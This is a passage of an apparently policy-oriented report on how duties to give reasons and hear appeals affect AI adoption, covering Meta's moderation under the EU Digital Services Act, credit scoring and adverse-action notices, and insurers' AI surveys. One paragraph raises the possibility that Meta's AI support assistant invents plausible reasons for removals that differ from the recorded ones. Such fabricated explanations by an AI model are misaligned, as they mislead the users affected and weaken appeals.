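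The risk will grow if the AAA moves into consumer and employment disputes, as Bloomberg reports it eventually expects to. Quinn Emanuel says that parties can agree to the AI process before a dispute arises. Two builders can make that choice freely, but a company could put the same agreement in terms that its customers accept without reading. Those customers would then have little practical ability to use the veto that has slowed adoption so far.

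The American Arbitration Association (AAA) could fairly easily show how carefully its arbitrators review drafts. It could start by publishing how often they change the result, though a low figure might mean either that the drafts are excellent or that the arbitrators read them carelessly. A better test would be to plant a serious error in the drafts for realistic mock cases and give them to arbitrators who don't know which cases are mock. If they caught the error in all of 60 such drafts, the true rate of missed errors would probably be below 5 per cent. The AAA would have to stop describing the arbitrator's signature as a safeguard if they missed it in 20 of the 60.

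## Content moderation

Online platforms automated much of their moderation long before language models could review posts. The EU's Digital Services Act then required platforms to give users reasons for moderation decisions and a way to appeal them, but there is little sign that these requirements slowed automation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since reportedly used language models for about half of the reviews that people used to do.

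### How a post comes down

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes several layers of software. Facebook limits how quickly an account can post, which stops some bots. Matching software compares each new post with material that Meta has already removed, and Meta usually deletes exact or near-identical copies. If a post matches nothing, a machine-learning model can leave it alone, show it to fewer people (demotion), delete it or send it to a human reviewer.

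Reviewers also see posts that users have reported. Software sorts their queue so that a suicide threat or a fast-spreading post comes before an old insult. The reviewer decides whether the post breaks Facebook's rules. If the reviewer removes it, its author can usually appeal.

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU, not counting adverts and Marketplace listings. Software made 81 per cent of those removals, but the share varied enormously from rule to rule:

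| Rule | Removals | Automated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.6 million | 54% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

These figures come from one company over the same six months, and it had to give nearly the same explanation whichever rule it enforced. The freedom to leave decisions unexplained therefore can't account for the gap between nudity and bullying. Software can often recognise a naked body from the picture alone, but the words "you're dead" might be a threat or a joke between friends. Re and Solow-Niederman's theory, that institutions adopt AI first for decisions that already look like rules, fits this pattern much better than the claim does.

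Spam is the most automated category of removals, and the Act's duty to give reasons is weakest there because it exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Excluding spam, software still made 66 per cent of the removals.

### What users learned when people decided

Human review was not much more open than automated review. Meta paid contractors such as Accenture to have people check posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Until Facebook published these reviewers' guidelines in April 2018, someone whose post was removed could only guess which of the general standards the reviewer had applied.

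That same month, Facebook began to accept appeals over individual posts it had removed for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence, about five years before the EU required it to. This weakens the before-and-after test, because the Act expanded an appeals system that Facebook had already begun to build.

### Language models and the review queue

In May 2025, Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas (WYSU, 2025). In a March 2026 post, it announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). People would still write the rules and test the systems. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), they would also make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

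Meta seems to have shifted to AI moderation quickly. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), in which the company said in March that it was only beginning to deploy the new systems.

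Half of human review requests is much less than half of all moderation, since software already made most of the decisions. People made about 4.5 million of Facebook's EU removals in the first half of 2025. If language models had taken over half of those, the automated share would have risen from 81 to 91 per cent. The effect would be far larger under rules that people had mostly enforced. If bullying were one of the types of content where AI replaces nine-tenths of human decisions, the automated share would go from 15 to about 91 per cent. (This is only a rough guide, because reviewers also spend time on posts that they leave up.)

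*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60 per cent, but cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. Moderation may be easier to hand over to AI than most office work, because each decision is short and Meta has a huge stock of past ones.

People familiar with the plan told the Financial Times that it would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's spending on AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says the models do the job better.

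### How accurate the models are

Meta told the newspaper that tests since March had shown language models making 13 per cent fewer errors than people and catching 10 per cent more violations. These gains are modest, but Meta's March post reported larger ones. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. However, these were early tests, and Meta chose which ones to publish.

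Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting the model enforce anything. Some employees told the Financial Times that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts, and that Meta was moving too fast without good enough measures of performance. Meta rejects these claims.

The best later figure is enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at over 90 per cent on Facebook and over 87 per cent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91 per cent on Facebook and around 92 per cent on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026. Precision stayed about the same on Facebook and rose on Instagram while the models took over much of the reviewing.

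The models may not be the reason for the improvement. Since January 2025 Meta has concentrated its automated searches on illegal content and the most severe violations, and a company that removes only the clearest cases will make fewer wrongful removals even with the same reviewers. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 per cent during 2025, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. Precision also doesn't count the harmful posts that Meta failed to remove.

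At 91 per cent precision, nine in every hundred removals are wrong. Applied to Facebook's EU removals in the first half of 2025, that rate would mean about 2.1 million wrongful removals. Meta also divides its mistakes by everything that people post, which gives an error rate below 0.1 per cent. Both rates can be right, but the 9 per cent rate is the relevant one for a person whose post has been removed.

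### The duties in the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a service to give the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments for it or suspends an account. The service must give the grounds and the facts, say whether it used software to find the post or decide what to do, and explain how the user can challenge the decision. All but the smallest platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database.

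Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means". The Act does not set a minimum amount of human attention. A platform might let a model propose every answer and have an employee quickly approve them, and the user would find it hard to tell.

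Under Article 21, a user can then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and is free for users.

### Whether automation slowed

More than two years after these duties took effect, Meta was replacing human reviewers with language models faster than it had publicly said it would. This suggests that requiring reasons and appeals does not slow AI adoption much.

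The Act could still have slowed the growth of automation slightly, but the platforms' older reports are a poor baseline for checking this. They used different formats, and the European Commission notes that they also covered different periods, because each of the largest services started on a date that depended on when the Commission had designated it. Meta's large cut in moderation during 2025 makes even its own figures hard to compare over time.

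Under the cost model, the duties would probably have little effect because they add relatively little cost. Giving reasons costs almost nothing when the software has already recorded which rule a post broke and can put it into a template. Complaints cost more because people have to be involved. Users appealed 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Spending one minute on each would take about 800 full-time staff across all platforms, and spending five minutes would take about 4,000. Companies of this size can afford that, especially if they save billions on first decisions.

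Appeals may make automation easier. Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise online. These decisions are unusually good training material because someone has looked again at a case that the first decision may have got wrong.

One detail in Meta's report supports the claim. Article 16 of the Act lets people notify a platform of content they believe is illegal, and Facebook received about 654,000 such notices from users in the first half of 2025. People reviewed all of them except duplicates, for which Facebook reused the earlier human decision. Software made 81 per cent of removals in the same six months, but Facebook kept people on the decisions for which the law held it most directly responsible. However, there were also far fewer of these notices, and deciding whether a post is defamatory in Austria is harder than spotting spam.

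A comparison between regions would be a much better test of whether the duties slow AI adoption. Facebook applies the same Community Standards worldwide, but only users in the EU have these rights. If the duties do slow adoption, Meta should have moved reviews from people to AI sooner in Brazil, for example, than in Portugal, where people post in the same language. Meta could publish the share of decisions that are automated under each rule, by country and month. Similar shares everywhere would suggest that the duties matter little, or that running one system worldwide is cheaper.

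### Reasons written for a database

In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms, according to the Commission, and the rest concerned content that someone had reported as illegal. A platform can therefore state the correct reason for a decision while applying a rule that it wrote and can change whenever it likes.

The 2023 audit covered all 353 million statements that the eight largest social networks filed in the first 100 days of the Commission's database. The researchers compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X, formerly Twitter. They partly attributed the problem to the database, whose categories did not always fit what the platforms had to report. Filing may have improved since then, but the Commission's figure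 of 43 per cent for fully automated decisions still depends on what each platform chose to enter.

A statement can also be consistent but too vague to help the user. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* describes a Czech photographer who disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. A notice that cites the nudity rule is enough for a statistician, but it doesn't tell the photographer whether Facebook missed the blurring or thought it insufficient. The Appeals Centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

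Meta now offers an AI support assistant that helps users see why Meta removed their content, typically answering in under five seconds. The assistant could give much more specific reasons if it looks up what the moderation system recorded at the time of the decision. If it instead writes a plausible explanation from the post and the rulebook, its reasons may not be the real ones.

### What happens on appeal

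Platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million appealed decisions, or almost 50 million. Outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Both figures show that the right to appeal is worth having, though neither is the error rate for moderation as a whole. Outside bodies also reviewed very few disputes compared with the 23.8 million removals that Facebook alone made in those six months.

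The Appeals Centre's figures for April 2025 to March 2026 allow some comparison between Meta and its rivals. They cover only cases in which the centre saw the disputed content:

| Platform | Overturned when the post had been removed | Overturned when the post had been left up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 55% | 55% |
| Instagram | 47% | 71% |
| TikTok | 49% | 63% |
| YouTube | No figure | 53% |

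TikTok does about as well as Meta's networks on removals. Its gap of six points from Facebook could easily be chance, because the centre reviewed only 83 of TikTok's removals. TikTok looks worse on posts that it left up after users reported them as hate speech. The centre disagreed with 83 per cent of those decisions, against 61 per cent for Facebook. However, campaign groups sent in many of these posts and may have picked different kinds from different networks. The table also can't show whether more automation leads to more mistakes, because it doesn't separate software's decisions from people's.

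The language of a post probably affects how well it is moderated. The Slovak association digiQ sent the centre posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups, and the centre disagreed with the platforms in 84 per cent of the cases where it could see the content. Most of these posts were hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that had never been assessed. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. In a language with hardly any reviewers, the alternative to an AI decision is often no decision, so AI could be a clear improvement. It will help less if nobody who reads the language can hear appeals. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the internet rights group APC, says that appeals in smaller markets were already getting slow or inadequate responses. It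 adds that Meta's layoffs in May 2026 included members of its integrity teams, which work on abuse and disinformation.

### Content that never reaches the reviewer

The Appeals Centre never saw the content in most of its cases. When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default, as it did in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions. Counting these with the cases it reviewed would give users a success rate of 88 per cent, but that figure would not measure how good the platforms' decisions were. A default decision may not help the user either, because the platform is free to ignore it. The centre says it still gets no consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions.

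Account suspensions are by far the worst case. People in the EU sent the centre more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them, about 2 per cent. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post that led to the suspension, or send the user's profile description instead, which is of little use.

If a platform really cannot find the post, it probably could not have given the user the facts behind the suspension, which Article 17 requires it to do. Across all platforms, the centre overturned only 35 per cent of the suspensions it reviewed, so platforms may be right more often about accounts than about posts. But the centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions, all cases in which the platforms produced evidence, and these are not a fair sample of the thousands in which they didn't.

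Meta says people will keep making the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. This is its most important promise about human judgment and one of the hardest for outsiders to check. A reviewer at Meta may be studying each suspended account carefully or approving whatever the software suggests, and the centre would receive no evidence in either case.

Platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission are now discussing standards for handling these disputes. One obvious standard would be for platforms to keep the post that triggered a suspension for at least as long as the user can challenge it, and to record whether a person or a model made the decision. Illegal material such as child-abuse images would need separate treatment, though the Appeals Centre doesn't take those cases.

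## Credit decisions

In 1976, Congress required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Many loan officers still relied on their own judgment at the time. Lenders then adopted credit scoring so widely that almost no one now gets a credit card without it. By contrast, software was already making most moderation decisions when the EU required platforms to explain them. Of all the cases, credit is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that AI spreads fastest where institutions don't explain their decisions.

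### From loan officers to scores

A loan officer in the 1950s might ask for references, look over an applicant's job and debts, and decide whether he seemed reliable. If the officer refused the loan, he did not have to say why. In 1958 Fair Isaac, a California firm founded by an engineer and a mathematician, built a scoring system for a lender called American Investments. Such a system gives applicants points for facts that predicted repayment among past borrowers, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off.

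Lenders therefore began using scoring when they did not have to explain their decisions, as the claim would predict, but its biggest gains in adoption came later. Fair Isaac, now called FICO, launched its general-purpose score in 1989. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American mortgages from lenders, endorsed the use of scores for home loans. *What's the Point of Credit Scoring?* (Loretta Mester, 1997) cites a 1996 Federal Reserve survey of banks. Among banks that used scoring in their credit card business, 97 per cent used it to approve applications and 82 per cent used it to choose whom to invite to apply.

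The duty to give reasons may have done little to slow scoring because scoring makes the duty easier to meet. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the notice rule, the reasons for an officer's refusal must relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed. Somebody has to remember those factors or write them down, whereas a scorecard has already recorded them. Under the earlier cost model, such a duty favours automation.

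The law also gave scoring a small advantage. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), lets lenders use age as a predictor in a statistically sound scoring system, provided it doesn't lower elderly applicants' scores because of their age. Officers who rely on judgment have less freedom to consider age.

Even within lending, the order of adoption runs counter to the claim. Lenders first scored consumers, who have the strongest right to reasons. Scoring of small businesses took off only in the mid-1990s. By January 1998, 62 per cent of 99 large banks were using it, as Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley found in *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending* (2001). Bankers still use a lot of judgment in lending to big companies, which have a weaker right to reasons than consumers. Differences between the loans probably explain this order better than the law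 does, but the law clearly didn't lead lenders to adopt scoring first where the right to reasons was weakest.

### Machine learning in underwriting

Machine learning is closer than a points table to what most people now mean by AI, but the evidence on its use in lending is patchier. Upstart, an American lending platform built around machine learning, reported in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of its loans were processed without human involvement. That figure covers only loans that Upstart's partners made, so it gives no information about refusals.

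In January 2025 the CFPB published a special edition of its *Supervisory Highlights* on advanced technology. Its examiners had found that some credit card lenders used scoring models with more than a thousand variables, and they told some lenders to test whether their method of picking reasons for refusals worked. Those lenders had adopted the models before properly checking the explanations, even though they had a legal duty to explain refusals.

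In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent used AI, but only 2 per cent of the uses they described involved fully autonomous decisions. Like the Census survey, it didn't count decisions, so it doesn't show how many software makes.

American mortgage lending has been slower still. Lenders continue to rely on "Classic" FICO scores, versions of which are more than 20 years old and which are not due to be retired until 2028. The cause may be less the duty to explain decisions than the need for thousands of lenders and investors to use the same score. But the duty could plausibly affect which models lenders choose, even if it has little effect on whether they automate. A survey that groups points tables with machine learning would not show that effect.

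### How a scorecard produces reasons

Once an application is complete, an American lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender denies the application, it sends an adverse-action notice with either the principal reasons or instructions for getting them. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

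Suppose a bank's scorecard has five factors and a cut-off of 200, and a woman applying for a loan scores 140.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Debt relative to income | 22 | 42 | 20 | 45 | 23 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 28 | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| Time in current job | 18 | 30 | 12 | 33 | 15 |
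| Payment history | 50 | 58 | 8 | 72 | 22 |
| Recent credit applications | 40 | 44 | 4 | 46 | 6 |
| **Total** | **140** | **202** | **62** | **223** | **83** |

A bank can choose its reasons for denying credit by comparing the applicant with people who just passed or with all applicants. The CFPB accepts both methods, and any other with substantially similar results. If the bank gives an applicant her three largest shortfalls, her letter will list debt, length of residence and time in her job under the first method, and debt, payment history and length of residence under the second. Both letters are accurate, and they would list the same four factors in a different order if each gave a fourth reason.

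Neither letter has to tell her much. The bank can write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short, how many points she lost for it, or how far she was from passing. It must include a factor that mattered, such as the age of a car, even if the connection with repayment looks odd. If she improves on the three factors in the first letter until she matches the people who barely passed, her score rises to 190 and the bank refuses her again.

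When a lender combines a scorecard with an officer's judgment, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If her score is borderline and an officer refuses her after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both stages. This is a sensible rule for human sign-off generally, because it stops an institution from attributing a machine's refusal to a person who only confirmed it.

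### When the model is not a sum of points

A scorecard is easy to explain because each factor adds a fixed number of points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed. Several attribution methods do this, and they can give different results.

Take another invented bank that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10 per cent. Its model puts a typical applicant at 4 per cent and the woman at 15 per cent. Her debt always adds 3 percentage points. Her short time in her job and her short residence add only 1 point each on their own, but 8 points together, perhaps because the combination was common among people whose lives were unsettled. Three methods then give these contributions:

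| Method | Debt | Time in job | Length of residence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Put one of her answers into the typical application | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Put one typical answer into her application | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A Shapley value is the average amount a factor adds when the analyst replaces the typical applicant's answers with this applicant's one at a time, in every possible order. Her time in the job adds 1 point if the analyst switches it before length of residence and 7 if after, so its value is 4. The three values add up to 11, the whole gap between her and the typical applicant. Lenders like the method partly because the values always add up to the whole gap.

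Every row of the table is correct, but the choice of method matters a great deal to her. The first method gives debt as the main reason, but paying it down to a typical level would lower her risk only to 12 per cent, and she would still be refused. With a typical length of time in her job, her risk would be 8 per cent and she would get the loan. The check described earlier, in which a tester corrects the stated factors and runs the application again, would expose the problem with a letter that mentioned only her debt.

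Real models have many more factors, and many of them overlap. If a model uses both income and average bank balance, one explanation method may attribute a decision mostly to income while another splits it between the two. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular methods often disagreed and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. However, a 2022 study by the research group FinRegLab and Stanford academics found that some of the commercial tools they tested on credit models reliably identified factors that mattered, although quality varied between tools.

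A lender can also avoid most of this problem by using a simpler model. In a 2018 FICO contest using home-equity loan data, a team from Duke University built a fully transparent model that was about as accurate as the opaque alternatives. Cofone and Strandburg argue that accuracy and explanation conflict less than institutions say, and this seems to hold up well in credit.

### The American duty since 2022

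In May 2022, the CFPB made explicit that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The following year, the bureau added that the checklists in its own sample forms were often not enough for AI models, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). For instance, if a card issuer cut someone's limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

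On 12 May 2025, the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal had limited legal effect because circulars are policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The statute, available on GovInfo, still accepts a statement of reasons only if it contains the specific reasons. State attorneys general, bank regulators and sometimes consumers can also enforce federal consumer finance law.

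*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), an article in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, with much the same message as the withdrawn circular. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page lists rules from 22 April and 1 May 2026 but not this circular. The omission is not conclusive, since the page is mainly about rules, but it would be strange for the bureau to reissue guidance it had scrapped a year earlier. The circular is best treated as unconfirmed until the bureau's own text is found, and the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on it.

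### Discrimination that a letter cannot show

An adverse-action notice gives one applicant the reasons for one decision, so she can't learn from it that a model rejects Black applicants twice as often as white applicants with the same ability to repay. For nearly 50 years, Regulation B addressed such patterns through the "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

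The CFPB removed that test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, neutral criteria now break the federal credit law only if someone designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or harm a group. This standard fits a biased loan officer better than a model, because a model can find a proxy in its data without anyone intending it to. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

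The effects test also gave lenders a reason to look for fairer models. The 2025 *Supervisory Highlights* describes how CFPB examiners used open-source software to find alternatives to some lenders' models. These alternatives appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well. A lender that faces liability only for intentional discrimination has less reason to look for such alternatives, and might prefer not to know whether they exist.

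The bureau defends the change by arguing that the Act's wording doesn't support liability for effects. Consumer advocates reply in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already read the same words, "on the basis of", to cover effects. Regulators under both parties had also read the Act that way since 1977. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a federal court to strike down the rule. Its co-plaintiffs include SolasAI, which sells software for finding discrimination in models and stands to lose customers under the rule.

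Claims based on effects are still possible for mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act, and in states with their own laws. Lenders must still give reasons for every refusal, but the threat of outside review has weakened much more for car loans than for mortgages, and more in some states than in others. These differences make it possible to test whether lenders adopt AI more readily where review is weak. If they do, they should now be moving to machine learning faster for car loans in states without their own effects test than for mortgages or for loans in other states.

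### Two European rulings

European law regulates credit scores through data protection rules. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Another article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

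A German bank refused a woman a loan after Schufa, the country's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked Schufa how it had calculated the score. The agency gave her a general description but kept the details and weights secret. It also argued that the bank, not Schufa, had made the decision about her.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it had only bought, and the credit agency could have refused to explain it because the lender made the final choice. This gap is very close to Davies's accountability sink, and the ruling closes it by making the agency answerable as well. How strongly a lender has to rely on the score is still open to dispute, so a lender could try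 to avoid the ruling by showing that it also considers other things.

In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her creditworthiness as too low. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a vague summary would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

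That suggestion resembles the second row of the attribution table, and it would be more useful to most applicants than an American list of factors. But American applicants get their notice without having to know their rights, while Europeans usually have to ask. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant can see.

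Schufa has since announced a simpler score with 12 criteria, designed so that consumers can work out the total themselves. The company presents this as a move towards transparency, and it would be too neat to credit the court alone. But it is another hint that a duty to explain changes the type of model more readily than the amount of automation. (The EU's AI Act also puts creditworthiness assessment in its high-risk category.)

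### The UK's change from a ban to permission

When the UK left the EU, it kept Article 22, which generally banned significant, fully automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as fully automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

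The change may offer a way to test whether legal protection slows AI, but credit is a poor place to run that test. British lenders could already automate online loan decisions if these were necessary for a contract, and many did. Any larger effect should appear in decisions that did not clearly fit an exception.

The change also doesn't remove a duty to explain, since people could get human intervention and contest the outcome both before and after February 2026. If automation speeds up, that would be evidence that the ban had held it back, but it would not show that institutions prefer to use AI where they don't have to explain their decisions.

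A rise in the figures might not reflect a rise in automation. Suppose a lender handles a million applications a year. Software decides 80 per cent alone, and clerks sign off on its recommendations for the other 20 per cent so that the lender can call those decisions human. If the clerks change one recommendation in a thousand, they affect 200 applications. After the reform, the lender could dismiss the clerks and report that full automation had risen from 80 to 100 per cent, although only 200 results would be different.

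Useful adoption data would show how often human sign-off changed the outcome each month, starting at least a year before the reform. The regulators' 2024 survey can't provide this. Banks that lend in both the UK and Ireland would make a good comparison, since Ireland kept the old rule. Decisions based on sensitive data would be a second comparison, within the UK. If automation grew just as quickly in both comparison groups as it did where the reform applied, the reform was probably not the cause.

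### Reasons without a second decision

American lenders must explain a refusal, but federal law doesn't make them reconsider it. Many will reconsider if an applicant calls, but they choose when to do so and which arguments to accept. As a result, there is no reversal rate for credit like the one for content moderation, and nobody outside the lenders knows how often a second review would change the decision.

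From 1 January 2027, lenders in Colorado will have to provide meaningful human review on request after an automated decision goes against someone, according to Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*. A federal adverse-action notice will count towards the state's disclosure rules. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as introduced, required far more than a signature: the reviewer needed authority to override the decision, had to consider the primary evidence and could not "default to the system output". The state has also adopted rules on when companies can decline a request for review, and extended its definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

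An applicant in Colorado can ask the lender to correct false information but can't demand a correction to the score itself (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's new rules start on the same day as Colorado's and require either an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions. They apply only if the software substantially replaces human decision-making, and the state's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that banks hold. Colorado's rules also cover software that only guides a decision, if it has a real effect on the outcome.

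Colorado requires companies to keep records for three years. If the attorney general collected figures on human reviews from lenders, the state could publish the first decent estimate of how often human reviewers find American credit models wrong. Reviewers who almost never disagree with the model would need to be tested with planted errors, as arbitrators would.

A second look doesn't help someone check the model. The woman with 140 points can verify that her debt is as high as the bank says, but she can't tell whether the bank gave debt too much weight or applied the same weights to everybody. Only someone with access to many decisions could check that, and outsiders are getting less data. The CFPB's May 2026 rule on small-business lending ended the collection of data on prices and reasons for denial. In August the bureau said it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts in its complaint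 database, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Most mortgage lenders still have to report why they refuse loans under a separate law, which makes home loans the easiest part of American credit to study.

Lenders don't owe an explanation to everyone who asks about a loan. Consumer Compliance Outlook explains that a general enquiry about loan terms doesn't trigger a notice giving reasons. An enquiry becomes an application only if the lender assesses the person and tells her she would be refused. Lenders can also make a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan. If she accepts it, she doesn't get a notice explaining why the lender refused her original request.

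People are least likely to notice an adverse decision when a lender never sends them an offer. Banks were already using scores to decide whom to invite to apply in 1996, and online advertising has made this targeting much more precise. If a model excludes someone from adverts for a cheap credit card, she receives no refusal that she could contest or ask the bank to explain. She may then take an expensive card because it was the one she saw.

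Regulation B used to cover "acts or practices" that would discourage people from applying because of race or another protected characteristic. Since July 2026 it has covered only statements and images, and a decision about where to advertise doesn't count as either. The NCLC expects this to lead to more digital redlining, in which lenders show their best products to some groups and steer others towards worse ones. Colorado's bill, as introduced, also left advertising and product recommendations out of its definition of a consequential decision.

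A regulator could still detect this with a fairly simple audit. It would create pairs of test profiles with the same income and credit history but different neighbourhoods or apparent ethnicities, and record the cards and rates offered to each. This would work even if the lender kept its model private and the people who missed the better offers never knew those offers existed.

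## Insurance underwriting and claims

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover someone and what to charge her, and she usually learns little except the price. In health insurance, she often also needs the insurer's approval before treatment, a step called prior authorisation. If a US health insurer refuses, it generally has to tell her why and hear an appeal. The same company therefore has to explain a refused treatment far more fully than a high price. If AI spreads fastest where institutions don't explain their decisions, insurers' use of it should be further along in pricing than in refusals.

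More health insurers use AI to handle claims than to set prices, but they say they mostly use it to approve requests and leave denials of treatment to people.

### What customers find out

Car and home insurance pricing gets a fair amount of outside review, even though customers get few reasons for their prices. If a driver's renewal price rises partly because of a credit report, federal law requires the insurer to tell her. The law doesn't require this if the increase came from telematics, meaning data the insurer itself collected about her speed and braking. She can shop around but can't appeal the price. State regulators see more than she does, because most states make insurers file their car and home rates, and some must approve the rates before insurers use them.

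*Testimony of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2025), from the association of the states' chief insurance regulators, lists ways insurers use AI in underwriting and pricing, including telematics, risk scores, analysis of inspection photographs and retention modelling, which estimates how likely a customer is to stay. An insurer could use a retention model to charge more to people who rarely shop around. Some states forbid this, but a customer would see the higher bill without being told the reason for it.

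Insurers use AI to assess damage, look for fraud and help decide how much to pay on claims. A policyholder whose insurer offers too little for a dented car can complain to the state or sue, but has no appeals system comparable to the one in health insurance.

### Four surveys of insurers

The regulators have surveyed four types of insurer about AI:

| Type of insurer | Use, plan to use or are exploring AI | Date of survey report |
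|---|---:|---|
| Health | 92% | May 2025 |
| Car | 88% | December 2022 |
| Home | 70% | August 2023 |
| Life | 58% | December 2023 |

These percentages include companies that were only considering AI, although they are often quoted as rates of use. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that, of 93 health insurers, most of them large, 84 per cent used AI, 3 per cent planned to and 5 per cent were exploring it. The figure in Hilton (2023), *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*, also combines use with interest.

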